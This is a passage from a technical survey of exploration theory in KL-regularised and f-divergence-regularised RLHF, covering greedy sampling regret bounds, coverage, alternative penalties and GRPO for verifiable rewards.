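*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) makes a related distinction for systems that use the learned reward to choose a single reply. These systems only need the estimate to rank the best reply first. In the two-reply example, an error of less than 1 in the gap leaves the ranking correct, although the random policy π_R still differs from π*. If the best reply in every context leads the others by at least a fixed margin, the loss from choosing the top-ranked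 reply can reach zero while KL-regularised regret is still growing. Without such a margin, nearly equal replies can keep switching rank, and a learner may need many more trials to rank them than to give them nearly correct probabilities.

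## Whether exploration needs a bonus under a KL penalty

KL-regularised UCB relies on a bonus that is hard to compute for a general class of reward functions. In October 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* showed that a learner can achieve logarithmic regret without a bonus. The learner fits a model to the data and draws replies from the policy that would be best if the model were correct. However, the regret bound gains a factor that is exponential in η.

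### How far a policy can move from the reference

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let π_R be the exponential policy for any such reward function R. Then for every reply,

e^(−η) ≤ π_R(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ≤ e^η.

This holds because the ratio equals e^(ηR(x, a)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of e^(ηR) over replies from π_ref. The numerator and Z(x) both lie between 1 and e^η, so the ratio lies between e^(-η) and e^η.

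The lower limit produces exploration because a greedy learner takes every action with at least e^(−η) times its probability under π_ref, however poor the action looks.

In the earlier example where the unpenalised greedy learner got stuck, action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 2 gives 1 three times out of four but happens to give 0 on its first trial. If π_ref chooses both actions equally often, the penalised learner next takes action 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(η/2)). This probability is 38% at η = 1 and 7.6% at η = 5, so the learner soon corrects its estimate, but at η = 50 it is only about one in 72 billion.

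### Greedy sampling from comparisons

The algorithm starts with π_ref as its current policy and repeats three steps.

1. Observe a context, draw one reply from the current policy and one from π_ref, and ask which is better.
2. Find the reward function R̂ under which all the answers so far are most probable.
3. Make the exponential policy for R̂ the new current policy.

XPO collects the same pairs as this algorithm. The two are identical if XPO's extra term is set to zero and its candidate policies are the exponential policies of the candidate rewards.

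The regret counts only the reply from the current policy. The other reply always comes from π_ref, so it never improves. In the three-reply example with η = 5, the value of π_ref is 0.17 below the best, so a service that showed customers both replies would lose about 1,700 in value over 10,000 rounds from the π_ref reply alone.

The method also works for preferences that no reward function can produce. The goal is then a von Neumann winner of a game in which each player also incurs its own KL penalty. The equilibrium policy satisfies

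π*(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) exp( η P(a beats π*) ).

A winning probability lies between 0 and 1, so the same two limits hold. In each round, the learner fits the winning probabilities and uses the equilibrium policy for them. Its regret is the gap between the equilibrium value and the value it gets against the strongest opponent. Ye and colleagues' earlier guarantee for this problem required on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, whereas greedy sampling needs on the order of 1/ε.

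### The proof without optimism

In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang and colleagues extended the argument to scalar rewards. The learner draws one action from its current policy and fits R̂ by least squares.

The loss in round t is at most η times the expected squared error of R̂ under a policy π′, which is the exponential policy for some mixture of R̂ and R*. KL-regularised UCB uses optimism to replace π′ with the learner's own policy. Without optimism, the proof relies on the two limits, which imply that π′ gives no action more than e^(2η) times the probability that any past policy gave it. The expected squared error under π′ is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average over all past policies. Least squares keeps that average down to order log(NT)/t, where N is the number of candidate functions. Summing over rounds gives regret of order

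η e^(2η) log T log(NT).

This bound does not contain the eluder dimension, because every past policy gave every action at least some minimum probability. In the earlier example where each candidate function rewards a different action, the eluder dimension is 999 with 1,000 actions. But if η = 1 and π_ref is uniform, the best policy takes the rewarding action only 0.27% of the time, and a learner that never found that action would lose just 0.0017 per round.

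With K separate actions whose rewards can take any values, log N grows in proportion to K, so the bound does not conflict with the lower bound of order ηK log T.

The table compares Wang and colleagues' bounds, leaving out a shared factor of about log(NT). Here d is the eluder dimension for each type of feedback.

| Feedback | Greedy, using d | Greedy, without d | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
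| Scores | η e^(2η) d | η e^(2η) log T | η d |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | η e^(2η) d | η e^(2η) log T | η d |
| Comparisons, general preferences | η e^η d | η e^(3η) log T | η d |

The factor e^(2η) is about 7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 5. With score feedback and T = 10,000, the greedy bound that does not contain d is therefore smaller than the bonus bound when d exceeds 68 at η = 1 or about 200,000 at η = 5.

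For general preferences, the theorem in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives the factor as e^η, but its proof contains a term of order η³e^(9η), about 4 × 10²¹ at η = 5. Wang and colleagues reduced this to ηe^η, about 740 at the same η, by working directly with the KL divergence between the learner's policy and its strongest opponent.

### Whether the exponential cost is real

For K separate actions with scalar rewards, the upper and lower bounds of Ji and colleagues are both linear in η until the penalty becomes too weak to matter, so the learning problem itself does not require an exponential dependence on η. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether the greedy rule causes one.

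For scalar rewards, the two-action example shows that regret can grow exponentially in η without a bonus. Suppose the learner has two candidate functions that both give action 1 a reward of 0.5. One correctly gives action 2 an average reward of 0.75, and the other gives it 0. If the first trial of action 2 fails, least squares selects the wrong candidate. At η = 20 the learner then waits about 22,000 rounds on average before trying action 2 again, losing 0.25 in each round. A bonus would prevent this long wait. The first trial fails one time in four, so worst-case regret without a bonus grows at least like e^(η/2) when T is large enough. The upper bound grows like ηe^(2η), so the exact exponent remains unknown.

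A learner that compares its replies with those of π_ref does not get stuck in this way. Half of π_ref's replies are action 2, so action 2 appears in at least half the comparisons, whatever the current policy does.

This protection extends beyond the example. Let V be the variance of the error R̂ − R* under π_ref. When the learner compares any reply with a random one from π_ref, the expected squared error in the predicted reward difference is at least V. Past comparisons therefore limit V to order log(NT)/t. The loss is at most ηCV, where C is the largest ratio of π′ to π_ref over all replies. Since C is at most e^η, this argument reduces the factor e^(2η) in the Bradley-Terry bound to e^η. If π_ref takes K actions equally often, C is also at most K, so the exponential factor stops growing once e^η exceeds K.

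Greedy sampling still explores slowly when π_ref almost never gives the good reply. In the example where online DPO failed at η = 100, greedy sampling also takes about 125,000 rounds to draw the better action once, if its fitted model gives that action no advantage before then.

### What the simulations tested

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports simulations with six fixed actions and random contexts, each described by five numbers, and η = 1. For Bradley-Terry preferences, it compares greedy sampling with learners that add an elliptical bonus multiplied by 0.3 or 0.5. For general preferences, computing an optimistic opponent was too hard, so the learner compared with greedy sampling drew one or three candidate replies from the current policy and used the best as the second reply. Over five repetitions, the regret curves were similar, although greedy sampling ended with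 slightly higher regret. Further runs at η = 2 and η = 3 also converged.

These values of η are too small for us to learn much about an exponential dependence on η. The rewards also seem to fall outside the range the theory assumes. The experiment computes them by multiplying vectors and a matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so the average reward is about 3 instead of below 1.

Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a scalar-reward problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate functions. Over 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-regularised UCB at small and moderate η. The order reversed at large η, where greedy sampling sometimes kept choosing poor actions. This matches the theory, but we can't infer from such a small problem where the order would reverse for a language model.

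### Coverage by the starting model

How much greedy sampling loses in practice depends on the starting model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure its quality by the coverage coefficient

C* = max over x and a of π*(a|x) / π_ref(a|x).

With rewards between 0 and 1, C* is at most e^η, but it can be far smaller. Suppose a program checks the answers and the starting model is right 10% of the time. The best policy can be right at most 100% of the time, so C* is at most 10 at any η. If the starting model is right once in a million tries, C* is close to a million at η = 20.

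Roughly speaking, C* is the number of replies a learner must draw from π_ref before it finds a good one by chance. For online DPO, Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound by Xie and colleagues of order

min( C*, e^(ηR) )

labelled replies in the worst case, where R is the maximum reward. With its bonus, XPO needs only on the order of d²/ε² labels for policies described by d features, however poor the coverage.

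However, when coverage is poor, finding the reply takes many samples with or without a bonus. Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm that accesses the model only by sampling must draw at least min(C*, e^(ηR)) replies in the worst case, up to a constant, even if it can sample from every policy in the class as well as from π_ref. A bonus can still reduce the number of replies that need judging, which matters most when people do the judging.

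Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly achieves both aims. It needs a number of labels polynomial in d, η and 1/ε, and a number of draws polynomial in C* and the number of labels. When generating replies, it draws extra samples from the base model and uses them to narrow the search for informative replies. Foster and colleagues also proved that this extra sampling is necessary in a certain sense, because no label-efficient algorithm that explores only with policies from the class can run in polynomial time, even when coverage is good. Changing only the training loss, as XPO does, therefore can't produce an algorithm that is efficient in both labels and computation.

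A learner that receives only data from π_ref cannot avoid coverage at all. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, studied this case with S contexts and A actions. For a sufficiently strong penalty, they proved matching upper and lower bounds on the loss after n scored actions, of order

η S A C* / n,

up to logarithms. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty term from each estimated reward, the opposite of a bonus, so that the policy avoids actions for which it has little evidence. The explicit dependence on η is linear, but C* can be as large as e^η when π_ref rarely takes the good actions.

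### Bilinear preferences

Good coverage can also replace the exponential factor for a class of general preferences. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each reply by a vector φ of d numbers and assume that

P(a¹ beats a²) = σ( φ(x, a¹)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a²) ).

The unknown matrix Θ changes sign when transposed, so swapping the replies turns a winning probability of p into 1 − p. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this model can represent circular preferences. With d = 2 and a suitable Θ, the expression inside σ is the sine of the angle between the two vectors. Three replies spaced evenly around a circle then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

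The learner's first policy is greedy, but the second is an exploration policy that must produce features in every direction. Formally, the average of φφᵀ under this policy has smallest eigenvalue at least C_min > 0. The regret, which again counts only the first policy, is of order

min( η d⁴ log²T / C_min, d² √(T / C_min) log T ),

apart from constants that depend on the slope of σ.

The proof avoids the change of policy that causes the exponential factor. Let D be the distance between the learner's policy and its strongest opponent. If both players used the learner's policy, their first-order errors would cancel exactly, so the loss is at most about D times the error in Θ. The penalty also makes D² at most proportional to η times the loss. Together, these bounds imply that the loss is at most proportional to η times the squared error. The argument uses only the curvature of the penalty,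 so it does not require KL.

The new bound is linear in η, but its dependence on coverage can make it large. Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, C_min cannot exceed 1/d. At d = 10, the factor d⁴/C_min is therefore at least 100,000, which is more than e^(2η) at η = 5. The exploration policy must also be able to reach every direction in feature space, so Lee and colleagues have replaced the bonus with an assumption that the learner already has such a policy.

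### When only the top-ranked reply matters

Kang uses the term temperature-zero regret for the loss from always choosing the top-ranked reply. If â(x) is that reply and a*(x) is the truly best one, the loss in a round is

E_x[ R*(x, a*(x)) − R*(x, â(x)) ].

The learner still collects comparisons with its random greedy policy. Kang proved that, under a margin condition, the total of these losses stays below a constant that does not depend on T. With a fixed margin, a reward function that ranks the wrong reply first must predict some comparisons noticeably worse than the true reward function does. The probability that such a function still fits best after t comparisons shrinks exponentially in t, so the sum of these probabilities over all t is finite.

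The finite sum can be enormous. If every candidate reward stays within 1 of its average under π_ref, the constant for pairwise comparisons contains a factor of order e^(8η), which is about 3,000 at η = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at η = 5. The factor again comes from relating the learner's changing policy to π_ref. If all the comparisons come from π_ref, the factor disappears and the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

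The margin condition is also very strong, because it requires the best reply to lead by a fixed amount under every candidate reward function, including the true one. Suppose one candidate ranks reply A first, another ranks reply B first, and the class allows a gradual change from one to the other. Some candidate in between must then have a tie for the best reply, which violates the condition. For linear rewards with a convex set of parameters, or any other class without gaps, the condition can therefore hold only if all the candidates agree on the best reply, in which case the learner has no temperature-zero regret to begin with. The theorem is informative only for classes with gaps, such as a finite list of candidates.

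Kang's simulation reuses the Bradley-Terry problem with six actions but draws both replies from the current policy. Kang searched random versions of the problem until one had a margin of at least 0.2 in all 20,000 contexts. The 47th version met this requirement, with a smallest margin of 0.27 and an average of 1.90. Over 50 runs at each of η = 1, 2 and 3, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero within the first 100 rounds. The fitted class violates the margin condition because it includes a function that gives every action the same reward, as Kang acknowledges. Fast learning in this simulation therefore does not depend on the full condition, but the problem was unusually easy.

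## Replacing KL with other f-divergences

Greedy sampling explores because the KL penalty leaves every action at least e^(−η) times its reference probability. This lower bound depends on the shape of the penalty, so other penalties lead to different amounts of exploration. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, cite practical uses of other penalties, including adding a chi-squared term to KL to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors and using forward KL to align diffusion policies. They then prove regret bounds for a family of penalties.

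### The family and its best policies

An f-divergence compares two policies through the ratio u = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x):

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π_ref(a|x) f(u_a).

The function f is convex, with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. The penalised objective is average reward minus (1/η) D_f.

| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | f′ as u → 0 | 1/(u f″(u)) |
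|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | u |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(u + 1)) | −∞ | 1 + u |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2 | 1/(2u) |
| Chi-squared mixed with KL | u log u + (u − 1)² | log u + 2u − 1 | −∞ | 1/(1 + 2u) |
| Total variation | half the distance from u to 1 | −1/2 below 1, 1/2 above | −1/2 | undefined |

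Reverse KL is the penalty of the earlier sections, and forward KL swaps the two policies. The last column will determine the regret constant.

To find the best policy for one context, attach a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(a|x) to zero. This gives R*(x, a) − (1/η) f′(u_a) − λ = 0, and therefore

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · (f′)⁻¹( η [R*(x, a) − λ(x)] ).

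The normaliser λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add to one. Raising it lowers every probability, so only one value works. For reverse KL, the inverse of f′ is e^(y−1), and λ is (log Z − 1)/η. Most other divergences have no such formula, and Wu and colleagues solve for λ numerically. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises λ by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged, so comparisons are still enough to find the best policy.

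The formula needs f′ to fall to −∞ as u approaches zero. To see why, suppose a policy gives some action no probability at all. Moving a small probability δ to that action changes the objective by about

δ × ( R*(x, a) − λ − f′(0)/η ).

If f′(0) is −∞, this change is positive however poor the action, so the best policy gives some probability to every action that π_ref might take. If f′(0) is finite, a poor enough action gets none. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the exact solution for both cases. For pure chi-squared it is

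π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · max{ 0, 1 + (η/2) [R*(x, a) − λ(x)] }.

In the earlier example, replies A, B and C have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the chi-squared penalty, the probability of reply A falls to zero once η reaches 12.5. At η = 20 the probabilities are 0, 0.45 and 0.55, whereas under reverse KL reply A would still be sampled about five times in a million. A greedy learner that drops an action after a few unlucky trials may never test it again, as can happen without a penalty.

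Total variation makes the policy change more abruptly. Moving probability δ from one action to another increases the penalty by at most δ/η, so the best policy takes all the probability from any action whose reward is more than 1/η below the highest reward and takes none from the others. A small error in a reward near that threshold can therefore cause a large change in the policy. Wu and colleagues exclude both total variation and pure chi-squared.

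### The three replies under other penalties

For forward KL, the formula becomes π_ref(a|x) / (η [λ − R*(x, a)]). At η = 5 the probabilities add to one when λ ≈ 0.92876, so reply C has probability 0.1/(5 × 0.02876), or about 0.70. The mixed divergence requires solving log u + 2u − 1 = η(R* − λ) for each reply.

| | π_ref | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
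| Reply B | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Reply C | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

Forward KL gives the best and worst replies more probability than reverse KL does, and the middle reply less. The mixed divergence keeps the policy much closer to π_ref because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

These differences arise because each penalty limits the ratios differently. For any two actions, f′(u_a) − f′(u_b) equals η times the difference in reward, which is at most η when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some action has a ratio of at least 1, so under forward KL every action keeps at least 1/(1 + η) of its reference probability. Some action also has a ratio of at most 1, so under the mixed divergence no action can become more than 1 + η/2 times as probable as under π_ref. At η = 5 that limit is 3.5, compared with 148 for reverse KL.

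The lower limits matter for a learner without a bonus. In the earlier two-action example with η = 50, after one unlucky trial of the better action, a greedy learner tries it again about once in 51 rounds under forward KL and about once in 72 billion under reverse KL. The mixed divergence raises this only to about once in 1.3 billion rounds, because its derivative behaves like that of reverse KL near zero.

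### Optimism for a general f

Wu and colleagues' first algorithm extends KL-regularised UCB to comparisons and to any f that meets the condition at zero. It starts from π_ref and repeats four steps.

1. Observe a context, draw one action from the current policy π_t and one from the previous policy π_{t−1}, and ask which is better.
2. Find the candidate reward function under which all the answers so far are most probable.
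3. Add a bonus to each action's estimated reward. The bonus is the uncertainty about the reward difference between that action and a second one, averaged over second actions drawn from π_t.
4. Make the best policy for these optimistic rewards, under the chosen divergence, the next policy.

The bonus is part of the reward estimate, whereas the General Exploratory Bonus is a term in the training loss. The opponent improves along with the learner. Regret counts only the action from π_t. The other action comes from the previous round's policy, so counting both would only about double the total.

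With N candidate reward functions and eluder dimension d, now defined for reward differences, the regret is of order

η C(f) d log(NT).

Wu and colleagues call this logarithmic, although for linear rewards the full bound contains log² T, as it does under KL.

The constant C(f) is the only new quantity. Wu and colleagues write h for the inverse of f′ and define C(f) as the largest value of h′(y)/h(y), where y = η(R − λ), over all contexts, actions and mixtures of candidate reward functions. At such a point h(y) is the ratio u. The derivative of an inverse function is one divided by the derivative of the original, so h′(y) = 1/f″(u). This gives

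C(f) = max 1/(u f″(u)),

the last column of the first table. It compares how strongly a change in reward affects an action's probability with the effect under reverse KL, where the value is always 1.

It enters the proof at the step where the KL argument turns the loss into a squared error. Let δ(a) be the error in the reward of action a, and define its sensitivity as

S(a) = π_ref(a|x) / f″(u_a).

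For small errors the loss is approximately

(η/2) [ Σ_a S(a) δ(a)² − ( Σ_a S(a) δ(a) )² / Σ_a S(a) ].

Under reverse KL, S(a) is π(a|x), and the expression is η/2 times the variance of the error. For other divergences, S(a) is π(a|x)/(u f″(u)), which is at most C(f) π(a|x). The loss is therefore at most η C(f) times an expected squared error. Optimism then ensures, as before, that the learner's policy collects data where that error is large.

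For the mixed divergence, the ratio is 1/(1 + 2u), so C(f) is below 1. C(f) is also below 1 for a penalty that adds reverse and forward KL, f = u log u − log u, for which the ratio is u/(1 + u). But C(f) is the largest value of the ratio over actions, which for the mixed divergence occurs at the action whose probability has fallen most relative to the reference. If any action's probability has fallen to 1% of its reference value, C(f) is at least 0.98. Weak penalties allow such drops, so they leave the mixed divergence with almost no advantage over KL.

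For forward KL, C(f) is the largest ratio u, which is at least 1 and can be very large. Suppose an action with probability one in a million under π_ref has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. At η = 5, the best policy under forward KL takes that action about 80% of the time, so u is about 800,000. This large value reflects a real difficulty, because a learner that hasn't found the action loses about 0.48 per round under forward KL. It loses only about 0.00003 under reverse KL, where the best policy rarely takes the action. The same formula gives a C(f) of at least 2 for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because some action always has a ratio of 1 or more.

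One detail of the theorem needs repair because the proof applies C(f) to optimistic rewards, which include a bonus and can lie outside the mixtures over which the theorem takes the maximum. Reverse KL and the mixed divergence are unaffected because their ratios never exceed 1, but forward KL may need a larger constant than the one stated.

Wu and colleagues describe their bounds as the first for online preference learning with general f-divergences, but Lee and colleagues had proved regret of order log² T earlier, in February 2026, for any strongly convex penalty (one whose curvature stays above a positive constant). Their result covers pure chi-squared, but it assumes that the learner already has a good exploration policy, whereas Wu and colleagues use a bonus to explore.

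### The version for scalar rewards

An appendix to the paper by Wu and colleagues adapts the optimistic algorithm to scores. The learner draws one action from its current policy, observes a noisy reward, and fits the reward function by least squares instead of maximum likelihood. The bonus measures uncertainty about the reward of that single action, so there is no second action to average over. The regret is again of order η C(f) d log(NT), with d defined for single actions. (As in the KL theorem, the printed confidence width is too large for this rate and needs a square root.)

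The proof for scalar rewards is also slightly simpler. The proof for preferences has to shift the estimated rewards by a constant, which doesn't change the policy, to make them at least as high as the true ones. With scalar rewards, the estimate plus the bonus is already optimistic. The scalar proof also doesn't need to convert errors in win probability into errors in reward. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the conversion changes the bound by only a constant factor, and the two bounds have the same form.

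### Sampling where the policy is most sensitive

Computing the bonus means searching for two candidate functions that agree on the past data and disagree about a new pair. The second algorithm avoids this search. It samples actions in proportion to their sensitivity,

π′(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) / f″(u_a),

with u computed from the current reward estimate. A reward error changes the policy most at actions with high sensitivity, so those are the rewards that the learner should estimate most accurately.

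Under reverse KL, π′ is the greedy policy itself. Under the mixed divergence, π′ shifts from the greedy policy towards π_ref. In the three-reply example with η = 5, π′ gives the replies probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 under the mixed divergence. Under forward KL, it gives reply C 98% of the time.

A comparison between two actions far apart in reward carries little information, and the algorithm corrects for this. It also defines π⁺, which is proportional to π′ times e^R̂, and π⁻, which is proportional to π′ times e^(−R̂). With probability 1 − p it draws both actions from π′, and with probability p it draws one from π⁺ and the other from π⁻. The value of p depends on the context and lies between 0.50 and about 0.56 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For an estimated reward gap g, the chance of drawing a given pair is then proportional to

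π′(a¹|x) π′(a²|x) / σ′(g).

Since σ′(g) is the information in one comparison, the algorithm draws uninformative pairs more often, by exactly the factor needed to compensate. It also weights contexts with higher total sensitivity more heavily in the likelihood. As a result, the estimate is most accurate in the directions where errors do the most harm. Wu and colleagues motivate π⁺ and π⁻ differently, as a way to keep exploring when a very wrong estimate makes an action's sensitivity nearly zero.

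The guarantee applies only in the limit of many rounds. For a reward function with d parameters, a final loss above C₀ d(1 + ε)/T has probability at most

exp( −(d/2) (ε − log(1 + ε)) ).

The constant C₀ is proportional to η and to the largest total sensitivity, which never exceeds C(f). For example, with d = 25 and ε = 1, the probability that the loss exceeds 50 C₀/T is at most about 2%.

This 1/T rate is weaker evidence of good exploration than the first algorithm's regret bound. It doesn't show how many rounds the learner needs before the limit is a good approximation, or bound the losses in the meantime. The proof also borrows from an earlier analysis of the KL case by Feng and colleagues the result that the estimate is normally distributed around the true parameters. It therefore assumes that the estimate converges to them, which is what exploration has to achieve.

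### What the simulations compared

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a problem with 10 fixed actions and random contexts. Five numbers describe each action and each context, and the reward is linear in the 25 products of a context number and an action number. They used greedy sampling and uniform sampling as baselines. They repeated each run five times with the mixed divergence and five times with the sum of reverse and forward KL.

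Both new algorithms converged, and the sensitivity-based one did best. Greedy sampling was competitive, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of its policy. The rewards seem to fall outside the range the theory assumes, as in the earlier simulations of greedy sampling under KL.

In a further experiment comparing the divergences, both algorithms had smaller losses under the two alternative penalties than under reverse KL. Wu and colleagues interpret this as agreement with the smaller values of C(f). But each loss is measured against the best policy under its own penalty, so a smaller loss need not mean that the algorithm learned more. In the three-reply example with η = 5, a learner that ignores all feedback and always uses π_ref loses 0.17 per round under reverse KL and 0.04 under the mixed divergence. The second loss is about four times smaller because the mixed penalty allows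 less improvement over π_ref.

The comparison is fairer if η is chosen for each divergence so that the best policies earn the same average reward. Reverse KL reaches an average reward of 0.72 at η = 5, while the mixed divergence needs η ≈ 24. The regret bound is proportional to η C(f), which at these settings is at least 23 for the mixed divergence and 5 for reverse KL.

The bound exaggerates this reversal. Suppose the learner overestimates reply C's reward by 0.1. At η = 5, the loss is 0.0052 under reverse KL and 0.0009 under the mixed divergence. Raising η to 24 for the mixed divergence increases its loss to 0.0040, so it is still slightly less sensitive to this error than reverse KL, but most of its apparent advantage came from a stronger penalty. In this example, forward KL at η = 5 has a loss of 0.0021, lower than the mixed divergence at η = 24, although its C(f) is at least 7. A smaller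 C(f) therefore does not predict a better final policy, or even a smaller loss from a given error.

### Offline data and strongly convex penalties

The difference between divergences is clearer in the offline version of the problem. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives only scored actions from π_ref.

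Under reverse KL, errors matter most at the actions that the best policy takes, and π_ref may rarely take them. The learner therefore subtracts an uncertainty term from its reward estimates. It then needs of order η D² log N / ε samples to come within ε of the best policy, where D² measures how well data from π_ref determine the rewards of the actions that the best policy takes. Poor coverage has an unavoidable cost. If C* is the largest ratio of the best policy to π_ref, some problems require at least on the order of

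min( η/ε, 1/ε² ) × C* log N

samples, for C* between 2 and e^(η/4).

If f is strongly convex, with f″ at least α everywhere, coverage drops out of the bound. The sensitivity π_ref/f″ is then at most π_ref/α, so the loss is at most

(η/α) E_{π_ref}[ δ(a)² ].

The data come from π_ref, so ordinary least squares already keeps this error small. The learner needs on the order of η log N / (αε) samples, and a matching lower bound shows that this rate is optimal. The mixed divergence has a strongly convex f, with α = 2, but reverse KL does not, because its f″ is 1/u, which approaches zero as u grows. Ignoring constants, at η = 20, ε = 0.01 and C* = 100, the lower bound for reverse KL is 200,000 log N samples and the upper bound for the mixed divergence is 1,000 log N.

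In simulations with two actions, Zhao and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as 1/n under both reverse KL and chi-squared. Changing π_ref affected the loss under reverse KL but not under chi-squared. They also ran experiments on the image dataset MNIST with two reference policies, one that chose actions uniformly at random and one that took a fixed action half the time and otherwise chose uniformly. The two policies led to clearly different losses under reverse KL until the sample was large, but under chi-squared the difference soon disappeared as the sample grew.

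In online learning from comparisons, pairing each action with one from π_ref keeps the variance of the reward error under π_ref to order log(NT)/t, as it does under KL. When f is strongly convex, the same inequality bounds the loss in round t by η/α times this variance. Greedy sampling therefore has regret of order (η/α) log T log(NT), where regret counts only the learner's own action. It needs no bonus, and the bound has no eluder dimension or factor exponential in η.

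Such penalties make exploration easier partly by making it less valuable. If a reply has probability one in a million under the reference policy, the mixed divergence at η = 5 keeps its probability below 3.5 in a million, so the learner loses almost nothing by never finding out how good the reply is. A developer who wants to discover excellent but rare replies would have to weaken the penalty a great deal by raising η, and the sample bound grows in proportion to η.

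### Policies built from f-divergences

One can also compare divergences by the plain reward of the policy they produce. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for policy gradient methods in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. These methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that sampled episodes suggest will raise its value.

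Such methods usually store a number θ(s, a) for each state and action and turn these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e^θ. Labbi and colleagues replace softmax with f-softargmax:

π_θ(·|s) = the policy π that maximises Σ_a π(a|s) θ(s, a) − D_f(π‖π_ref).

This is the best-policy formula again, with θ in place of ηR*. The penalty uses the same f, so the best penalised policy is the one with θ(s, a) equal to η times the best achievable value of taking action a in state s.

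Their main example is the Tsallis family,

f(u) = (u^α − αu + α − 1) / (α(α − 1)),

where α is now the family's parameter. It approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1 and forward KL as α approaches 0. At α = 2 it is half the chi-squared divergence. Values above 1 make f′(0) finite, so the policies drop some actions completely, and the analysis excludes them.

With softmax, learning can become extremely slow once the policy is nearly certain of a wrong action, because an action's sensitivity falls exponentially as its θ falls, and the gradient falls with it. With α = 0.5, the sensitivity falls only polynomially. When θ is 20 below the normaliser, the sensitivity relative to π_ref is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ with α = 0.5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with softmax.

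Labbi and colleagues weaken the penalty as the required accuracy ε gets smaller, so that the final policy is within ε of the highest reward achievable without the penalty. Their bound on the number of samples is exponential in 1/ε and in a power of the planning horizon for softmax, but polynomial for Tsallis with α between 0 and 1. The best α in their bound is about 11/(2 log(1/ε)), which gives on the order of ε^(−12) samples. This α is below 1 only when ε is smaller than about 0.004, where ε^(−12) is already far beyond any practical number of samples. The analysis also assumes that episodes can start in every state, so it does not address how a learner would explore to reach distant states.

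In their experiments, Labbi and colleagues changed both the policy function and the penalty in PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. They ran 25 random seeds per setting and tuned the penalty strength and step size separately for each α. No single α was best on every task. On CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, values of α below 1 slightly outperformed standard PPO, and the gap grew with more noise in the rewards. On DeepSea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves reaches the reward, α = 0.7 gave the highest returns and fastest learning on the larger grids.

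## Exploration with verifiable scalar rewards in language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks that a program can grade by checking a mathematical answer, running code against tests or verifying a formal proof. The program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No program can grade most conversation, which is why preference training relies on comparisons. In 2025 and 2026, verifiable rewards made scalar rewards central to language-model training again.

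DeepSeek described an influential early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's earlier work on reasoning had depended on supervised data that was slow to gather. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained a base model with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the standard KL-penalised objective is the same as in preference training except for the source of the reward.

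Because a reliable checker adds no noise to the reward, the learner's main difficulty is producing a correct answer in the first place.

### One training step

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. One step works as follows.

1. Sample a group of answers to the same question from the current policy.
2. Score each answer 0 or 1.
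3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the network to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO usually applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so a wasteful detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step.

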